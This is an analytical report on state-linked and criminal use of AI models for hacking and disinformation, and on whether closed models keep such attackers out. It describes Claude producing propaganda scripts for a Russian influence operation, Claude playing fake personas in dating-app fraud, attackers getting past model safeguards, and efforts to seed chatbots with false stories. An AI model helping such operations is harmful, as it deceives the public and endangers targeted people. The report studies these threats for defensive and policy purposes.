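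The attackers wrote their own messages in simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, but this does not show whether they were intelligence officers, contractors or freelance criminals. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* confirms that Dream did not attribute the attack to a specific group. Dream also could not tell which model the attackers had used.

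This may not have been the first such attack. Anthropic had already reported that GTG-1002 got into government agencies. Trend Micro, another security company, found that a group it tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped at every stage from the first break-in onwards, and in some cases the attackers got the data they wanted. Which attack was first depends mostly on how much human help an attack can have and still count as autonomous.

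### Who was behind each case

The table sorts these cases by the attackers' relationship with a government. "Independent" means only that investigators have reported no state link, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't show whether a link exists.

| Case | Who was behind it | What AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | State service (Russia) | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Chose targets, adjusted workflows | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |
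| GTG-1002 | State-backed (China); officers or contractors unclear | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | Chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Groups followed by TeamT5 | State-backed (China) | Reconnaissance and attack code | Handed over routine tasks | Attacks more than doubled; successes unknown |
| Chinese seller of hacking tools | State-backed, if the link to Mustang Panda holds | Helped to write decryption software | Ran the attack | Messages copied from a think tank |
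| GTG-50029 | Independent activist | Wrote tools, searched for weaknesses | Chose the targets and the cause | Access to at least 14 of 42 organisations |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Independent criminals | Nearly all the work in some thefts | Set goals, demanded payment | Data stolen from hundreds of companies or more |
| GTG-50020 | Independent criminal | Repeated one attack on many companies | Set the scope for each target | About 30 AI companies attacked; no access to the unreleased model |
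| Six-hour credential theft | Independent criminals | Scanned, fixed errors, collected logins | Wrote the instructions | Thousands of credentials stolen |
| Zhuhai hacker | Independent | Chose flaws and targets, tried to break in | Ran separate attacks by hand | AI attacks failed; manual ones succeeded |
| GTG-10007 | Unknown | Found flaws, scouted foreign governments | Developed tools, led intrusions in China | About 50 organisations targeted, several breached |
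| Taiwan intrusion | Unknown | Planned and ran most of the attack | Disguised it as a test | At least 85 accounts compromised |
| Mexican intrusions | Unknown | Helped at every stage | Directed the agent | Six government bodies compromised |

None of the 12 is a proven case of a tolerated group using AI. Black Basta is still the closest example, but the best evidence of what Russian officials knew is the German wanted notice, which appeared more than a year after the last of the leaked chats.

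Such cases may still be common, because neither a developer's records nor a victim's computers are likely to show what officials knew. Host governments may know about some of the independent attackers. The Zhuhai hacker is a plausible candidate, because Unit 42 has published the person's aliases and city. If Chinese police received Unit 42's evidence and did nothing, the case would start to look like toleration. For now, the best guide to what AI does for a tolerated ransomware gang is what it does for independent criminals in the same trade, such as the ShinyHunters affiliates.

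### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Anthropic warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, so they don't represent typical misuse. Counting them can't show how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. Security firms have a similar reason to publish dramatic cases, and they also sell protection. For example, Unit 42 ends its account of the Zhuhai hacker with a list of its parent company's products.

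Google's researchers described an incremental shift, but ten weeks later, in November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted a Google defence product based on its Gemini model. The threat may well have grown in between. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on recovering from intrusions by attackers using ready-made agent programs, which suggests that the problem was no longer limited to a few experiments.

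Other gaps in the evidence could make the danger look smaller than it is. A developer sees only the use of its own models, and Lee points out that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal misuse of theirs. Investigators learned about the Zhuhai hacker and the Chinese tool seller because files had been left in public view, and they are less likely to find more careful hackers.

Attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with a more capable model and no safeguards.

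The sources provide their weakest evidence on L, the damage from a successful attack. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions and notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions it found. It thinks AI has cut the cost of attacking but left the potential payoff largely unchanged. That would make it worthwhile for criminals to attack small organisations they once ignored, but would not by itself make an attack on a power grid more destructive.

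### Tests in staged networks

Staged tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows the whole network and can record every step. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack* summarises one by Unit 42. Its researchers built Zealot, a team of three AI agents, and gave it a single instruction in ordinary language. The agents specialised in mapping the system, attacking its applications and exploiting its cloud services. In a cloud environment on Google's servers, they went from first access to copying sensitive data in two to three minutes.

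Zealot completed the kind of attack that the Zhuhai hacker's agent could not, but the two used different models and software and worked under different conditions. A test network has to contain a way in if the test is to cover the later stages of an attack. The hacker's agent had to find a way in among thousands of real systems, and it failed. The Zealot test is therefore good evidence of how fast agents can move once they are inside a weak system, but not of how often they will get inside. Unit 42 concluded that AI mainly made existing weaknesses quicker to exploit and had created no new kinds.

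A fuller test would give the same exercise to people without AI, people using AI, and AI agents on their own, with defenders trying to stop all of them. Comparing the first two groups would show how much AI helps a criminal gang, and the third group's results would show how much the gang still needs its members, neither of which a vendor's single demonstration can measure.

### Faster defence

Defenders also use AI. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data GTG-1002 left behind, and the company argues that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them essential for defence. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time its researchers found an attacker whose code for exploiting an unknown flaw had, they believe, been developed with help from AI. The attacker planned to use the code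 widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Google also uses AI to find and fix software flaws.

Whether defenders' use of AI cancels the attackers' gain depends on how quickly organizations install repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers take 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company takes 30 days to install the repair, leaving it exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company changes nothing, it is exposed for 29 days. If AI also helps the company install the repair in 15 days, the exposure falls to 14 days, which is less than before either side had AI.

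Defenders will probably never fix every flaw, according to SecurityWeek, because new software introduces flaws as fast as developers repair the old ones. Defenders also differ in how much they can use AI. A large bank can test and install a patch within days, but a small hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot switch off, and finding flaws faster helps it little if nobody is free to fix them.

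## Whether AI-assisted disinformation reaches and sways its targets

Investigators can count the data a hacker steals much more easily than they can observe whether propaganda has changed what people think or do. Claims about propaganda often conflate its output (how much the operators publish), its reach (how many real people see it), its persuasion (whether those people change their minds) and its political effect (whether that alters a vote, a policy or someone's safety). AI plainly increases output, but the evidence gets weaker at each later step, and operators have reason to exaggerate their results to whoever pays them.

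### Private firms, local media and individuals

A state that wants to hide its role in propaganda gets someone else to publish it. Two private companies appear to share the work of Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign built on imitation news sites. According to DomainTools, an internet intelligence company, Structura registers the web addresses, runs the sites and tracks their readers, while the Social Design Agency handles strategy.

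Local media give better cover because the audience already knows them. Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, paid journalists and outlets up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina, according to leaked accounts in Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*. Some publishers admitted to Africa Confidential that they had taken money for articles, but said they hadn't known it came from the Russian state.

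Other firms sell influence to any customer. Anthropic banned an account linked to an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. The platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X and voter data for all 222 constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

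AI takes over much of the desk work in these arrangements, such as writing, translating, inventing reporters and supervising staff, but it helps less with distribution. allAfrica describes how a Central African journalist working for Wagner handed out 30 phones to young "influencers" in 2020 and arranged for paid experts to speak on the radio, while the Russians organised and financed demonstrations. A language model could now write the experts' lines, but someone still has to get the experts on air and bring people to the demonstrations.

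### The radio station in Bangui

Anthropic calls the Russian speaker's operation in Bangui GTG-04001. INPACT/AEOW's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) dates the operation's main outlet, Wagner's Radio Lengo Songo, to 2017. Politology is now close to being part of the Russian state, although its radio station sounds local. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of Politology after Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023, according to Forbidden Stories' *Russian agents*. According to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), a draft strategy in the network's own files includes a promise of SVR help in placing Russian agents of influence in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic.

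The operator chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The operator also had Claude remove stylistic habits that might reveal the text was AI-written. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommended which employees to keep after the operators had scored their articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and carried on. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

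This material reached the public because the operators already controlled ways to distribute it. The station broadcast daily on 98.9 FM, and Telegram channels and local outlets carried its stories. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster by giving it places on a Russian state-media training course in exchange for airtime.

AI accounted for little of the network's spending. The investigators who tipped off Anthropic had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude of a little over €20 a month each, according to INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). In May 2024, the network had set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run the station. OpenAI told the investigators that the people behind a related group of ChatGPT accounts had mostly used it to translate and summarise press reviews. These requests, as with Black Basta's letters, look like ordinary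 office work.

A daily broadcast lets people hear a message, but nobody has published a measurement of what listeners in Bangui came to believe. Politology's reports to its sponsors are a poor substitute because the network tends to exaggerate its results to Moscow, according to INPACT/AEOW's *Breached* (2026). The newly leaked files in that investigation also show that the network responded to earlier exposure by requiring staff to strip identifying details from anything they type into AI tools and by deciding to run models on its own hardware.

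### The French agency's news sites

GTG-54002, an operation that Anthropic traced to the French advertising agency LKM Company, found almost no audience despite publishing at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM registered the domains for the operation's roughly 70 sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites published the articles under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

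The operators used Claude as one stage in an automated publishing process. Every prompt specified the article's format, length and number of internal links so that software could publish the result. The operators had Claude rewrite the same real news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a sign of central coordination.

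Anthropic found little engagement from real readers and says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. The audience might have grown with more time, but the sites had already been running for some months and had attracted hardly anyone with an average of about 127 articles each.

Nobody outside the company knows who paid for the work. The sites carried 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported its government. Anthropic found no government directing the work and suspects that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict paid for it. Either a ministry or a private investor could have ordered the same articles, and such agencies sell this uncertainty as part of their service.

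### CopyCop and its sponsor

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a network of fake news sites tied to John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports at least 200 new sites by September 2025, in addition to 94 that had targeted Germany's election, for a total of roughly 300 that year. In 2024 the network was already publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

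Most of these articles are real news rewritten by an AI model to make a site look like a working local newspaper until its operators need somewhere to publish a fabricated story. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news when Recorded Future examined them. Fabrications such as forged documents and videos of false whistleblowers take more human work, and influencers spread them. Recorded Future (2024) found that the network had begun to gain traction with targeted content made by people, and expected the AI-written articles to have less impact on elections.

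Recorded Future thinks the network probably uses one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3. At a Moscow meeting in January 2025, Dougan mentioned using an uncensored Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. French television also filmed one of his scripts, which called a program for running models locally. The altered model makes clumsy mistakes, such as ending one article with the statement that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Dougan escaped the model developer's supervision but got worse text, which bears on whether closing models would hinder such groups.

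The evidence of Russian sponsorship is strong, though different parts of it come from different sources. The U.S. Treasury states in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and helpers in the United States. The money paid for an AI server, at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the apartment housing the server. The announcement does not name Dougan.

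Files that hackers took from Dougan's devices and published in November 2026 provide the personal link. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent proof of payment for the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. Khoroshevsky was a GRU officer working under cover as a deputy director of the think tank, according to *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026). The files came from an anonymous source, but German journalists spot-checked them, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email found among them (Bernhard, 2026, *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*).

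These payment records concern the websites, so the claim that the GRU paid for the AI server still depends mainly on the US government and earlier reporting by The Washington Post. SGDSN, the French government's security secretariat, more cautiously described the network as "potentially" coordinated by Russian intelligence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) notes that Dougan has consistently denied government ties. The hacked messages show a strained relationship. Dougan earned almost nothing, railed against Russian internet censorship and threatened to leave for Belarus.

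### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often compare the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper. Category One material stays within one community on one platform. Category Two material spreads to other platforms or other communities, and Category Three material spreads to both. Material reaches mainstream media in Category Four, and celebrities repeat it in Category Five. Category Six material provokes a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

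| Operation | Output | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Hardly anyone beyond its own accounts | Two (Anthropic's rating) |
| GTG-04001 | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four (Anthropic's rating) |
| CopyCop | Roughly 300 new sites in 2025 | Most sites drew little notice, but some stories entered mainstream politics | One or Two for the padding, at least Four for the most successful stories (estimated from Recorded Future's description) |

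The rating for Bangui probably overstates the operation's success. Nimmo's scale is meant to detect when material spreads beyond the accounts its makers control, but Wagner had paid for the radio station. An operation that buys a station starts near Category Four, however small the audience. The scale also does not measure whether the audience believes what it hears.

Anthropic found that, of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, those distributed by state media had the widest real reach. Even so, one Claude-written post on a Telegram channel of the Russian state outlet Sputnik drew only about 2,000 views. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about accounts tied to Rybar, a pro-Russian network. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that the campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of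 its accounts than on AI-written content alone.

### Whether AI-written messages persuade

Researchers can measure persuasion in an experiment because they control who sees what. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 percentage points further than reading a 200-word message from it, a gain of roughly 40 percent. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

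Effects on voters vary more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar tests in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

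*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined real propaganda from Dougan's site DCWeekly. It reports that the site published more after adopting AI and that, in an experiment, American readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

These results may not carry over to a covert campaign, because participants agree to take part and give their attention, whereas a fake news site first has to find readers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 10,400 people in which chatbots were roughly as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. After adding the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot, the researchers estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning,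 but they judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale up. Under the generous assumptions that all 2,000 views of the Sputnik post came from different people and that one in 50 changed their mind, the post would have persuaded 40 people.

Experiments could also understate the danger, since a covert operator can talk to someone for months while posing as a friend. Anthropic found that people linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, had done something similar. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know this. These conversations resemble the ones that persuade people in experiments, but nobody has measured whether they changed anyone's views.

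### False stories in chatbots' answers

Propagandists can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already trust. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian sites that French officials exposed in February 2024, published over 3.6 million articles that year. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, relays the view that the network mainly aimed to flood AI training data, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". It also cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

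Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. They blamed "data voids", topics that reliable outlets have covered so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly propaganda.

Much of the gap between a third and 5 percent probably comes from the choice of questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test that deliberately asked about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claims in about 70 percent of them. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer also casts doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the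 answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about 34 percent of all its answers. Mistral was also asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

These figures describe a worst case. They concern what chatbots find when they search the web, so they do not show that anyone has corrupted the models' training. To protect training, developers can leave Pravda sites out of the data, as TildeOpen's did. Searches need a different remedy, such as blocking sites. In one test, blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches removed them almost completely from its results, but the test was too small to show whether Claude's answers improved.

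Russian contractors are still trying to sway chatbots. Leaked Social Design Agency documents, which Bloomberg obtained, describe imitation encyclopedias meant for this purpose, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia infiltrates AI and search engines with massive fabricated news network* adds that a plan for Germany listed about 200,000 finished web pages and called for "training" six AI platforms a month. Such a plan is good evidence of intent, but it may exaggerate because the contractor had a sponsor to impress. A planted story also has no effect through a chatbot until someone asks about it. People who ask about an obscure village have probably heard the claim already, so the chatbot is more likely to confirm a rumour than to start one.

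### Distrust, small-language media and political effect

Some critics think that counting persuaded readers misses the real harm. Some argue that a flood of fakes makes people distrust all news, including accurate reports. Testing this would require tracking trust among people exposed to an operation and similar people who were not. Nobody appears to have done this for the three operations here, and sites with almost no readers, like LKM's, are very unlikely to have had this effect directly.

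Publicity about fakes may have more effect than the fakes themselves. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found that common ways of fighting misinformation also made people more doubtful of true information. Propagandists may even welcome the attention. When The Washington Post exposed Dougan's work with the GRU in 2024, he sent the article to all his friends. Those who expose an operation can limit the added doubt about true information by saying how few people the operation reached.

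The other version of the view is that AI lets propagandists flood media in smaller languages, where few journalists can rebut them. CopyCop added sites in Swahili and Turkish in 2025, and a lone operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 300 false stories in Bengali for rural viewers with limited literacy. But Anthropic found no evidence that the Bengali stories reached a wider audience, and LKM did not gain readers by using 20 languages. AI translation seems to matter most where the operator also has a trusted outlet, as in Bangui, or where a chatbot finds no better source to cite.

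Adapting a chatbot to a particular community also does not necessarily protect that community from disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models built on the same base with questions about ten disputed wartime narratives. The model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule.

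Evidence of political effect is the weakest. CopyCop targeted Germany's federal election in 2025 and two state elections in 2026, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over the targeting of the federal election. The summons was a response to discovering the campaign and doesn't show that the campaign changed any votes. Whether such meddling breaks the rule against intervention depends on whether it is coercive, which is a separate question from how many people it fooled.

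Propaganda can also do harm without persuading many people, if it helps turn the authorities against one person. In May 2024, Radio Lengo Songo published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. INPACT/AEOW describe the article as the first in a media storm against Figueira, and say that its account differs from the one in Politology's leaked files. The article predates the Claude account that Anthropic banned, but that account's operator later asked for real people to be named as militants, with a similar aim.

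## Whether closing models would keep them from state-tolerated attackers

A developer that keeps its model closed can refuse to serve attackers whom the police in their own country leave alone. This protects potential victims only if the developer recognises the attackers and stops them from coming back under another name, and if no other model is nearly as useful to them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a financial interest in the answer.

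### What developers can detect and stop

Many of the attackers investigators have described used closed American models. GTG-1002, GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the lone French-speaking activist all used Claude, and the Chinese start-up that sold hacking tools used ChatGPT. The groups TeamT5 described and the hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's models. These cases aren't a fair sample of what attackers prefer, because Anthropic reported so many of them.

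In every case in its September 2026 report, Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with authorities and other companies when it thought that was appropriate. For example, Anthropic banned the accounts of a Chinese studio that had built fake dating apps on models from several companies, and it alerted the other companies.

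The makers of the Chinese models don't publish reports of this kind, according to Lee in *Dark models*. *Dark models* also quotes TeamT5's chief analyst calling DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". Open weights only partly explain the lack of reports. DeepSeek also runs its models on its own servers for customers, so it could look for attackers among those customers and publish what it finds.

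Even a developer that tries to detect misuse can miss it. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people who talked with at least 25,000 users of the dating apps. The fraud was not visible in any single conversation because each one looked like ordinary role-play. Bans can also come too late. The French-speaking activist's campaign lasted a month, but ShinyHunters affiliates needed only about three hours to take over one company's cloud systems. Closing an account after such a theft may prevent another one, but it does not recover the stolen data.

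### Safeguards on open-weight models

A 2026 counter-terrorism benchmark tested 27 models and found that about a third of all responses gave meaningful help. Two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so safety did not depend neatly on whether a model was closed. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse well, but cannot stop others from removing its safeguards.

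Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that this hardly slowed the testers.

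*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and their result covers only the techniques they tried. GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards in 2025.

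According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments. This precaution resembles the staged access that Seger and colleagues recommended, but it could restrain attackers only until Z.ai published the weights.

Removing safeguards can make a model perform worse, and CopyCop's clumsy articles suggest that models without safeguards are not always good substitutes for closed ones. The largest models also need more computing power than most individuals own. But someone in a permissive host state could run a model without safeguards as a paid service, and customers would need only an account. Police who already ignore the gangs using such a service would have little reason to shut it down.

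### Stolen keys and resellers

A company that builds Claude into its own software receives a key, a string of characters that Anthropic uses to identify and bill the company. Anyone who copies the key can use Claude in the company's name. Anthropic explains that thieves can sell the keys, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity.

The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign on stolen keys, rotating among them so the traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they had broken into, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020, the criminal who moved from hotel-booking platforms to AI companies, also switched to victims' keys. The thieves took all these keys from Anthropic's customers, without breaking into Anthropic itself. Closing an account is harder in such cases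 because it may belong to a real business.

Other attackers buy access from resellers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and pass customers' requests through them. When Anthropic sees signs of this, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it. Buyers also risk being cheated. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to a different model that it claimed was Claude, and stole its customers' login details.

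The trade in stolen access shows that closing models does not fully keep criminals out. It also shows that criminals value closed models even though they could download another model for free. They may value Claude because it is better, or because it saves them from renting hardware. Losing access would reduce what they can do only in the first case.

Criminals have had much less success with models that Anthropic does not sell to everyone. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic has also seen no attempts to copy the abilities of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. Attackers may have had less opportunity, but a model with only a few vetted users also has fewer access keys to steal. A model is less fully closed when its developer keeps the weights private but sells access to almost anyone.

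### Distillation

Attackers can also benefit from a closed model they have never used if another developer distills it, which means collecting its answers and training a second model to imitate them. The developer does not obtain the closed model's weights, but can copy some of its abilities with much less time, money and computing power than it would need to develop them alone.

Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation of Claude by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It gives totals for five.

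| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba was active for all three months. The totals also measure effort, not how much ability the companies copied. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

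Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them, and saved exchanges for training. One of these requests came from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. A hacker who chose DeepSeek to avoid American supervision could in principle have been using Claude.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably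 aware of it.

China rejected the accusation. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also object that the advisory provided no evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears".

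China is right that distillation is ordinary. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal and is common elsewhere, and the US agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. But this does not address Anthropic's complaint that companies used false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys to get the answers. Anthropic's account of those methods is detailed, though it rests on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

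A model distilled from Claude can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that such a model can acquire dangerous skills in hacking or biology even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects. A tolerated gang can wait for a company to publish the improved model rather than organise the distillation itself.

Developers of closed models can still hinder the copying somewhat. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking abilities from Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Strong safeguards on one model may therefore just send people to the least protected model of similar ability. Similarly, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of false accounts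 when Anthropic closed its first, which had nearly 5,000.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities over time as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could slow further distillation, but it would not weaken models people have already downloaded.

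### How far open-weight models lag behind

How much an attacker loses by being shut out of a closed model depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Developers may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private.

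*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of four months behind closed models in general ability between January and May 2026. The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities, models and dates.

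In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than breaking into a well-protected company. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports newer tests, which suggest that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

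The number of months by which an open model trails closed ones does not measure how much less capable it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That April, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in ability when it tested two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, an attacker using a model a few months old may lack many of the newest abilities. But an older model works just as well for the many attacks that do not need them.

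Defenders can use the gap before a similar model arrives if they get the closed model first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited it to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, arrived about four months after the announcement. In that time, a software company can fix its products and its customers can install the updates, although replacing old equipment may take years.

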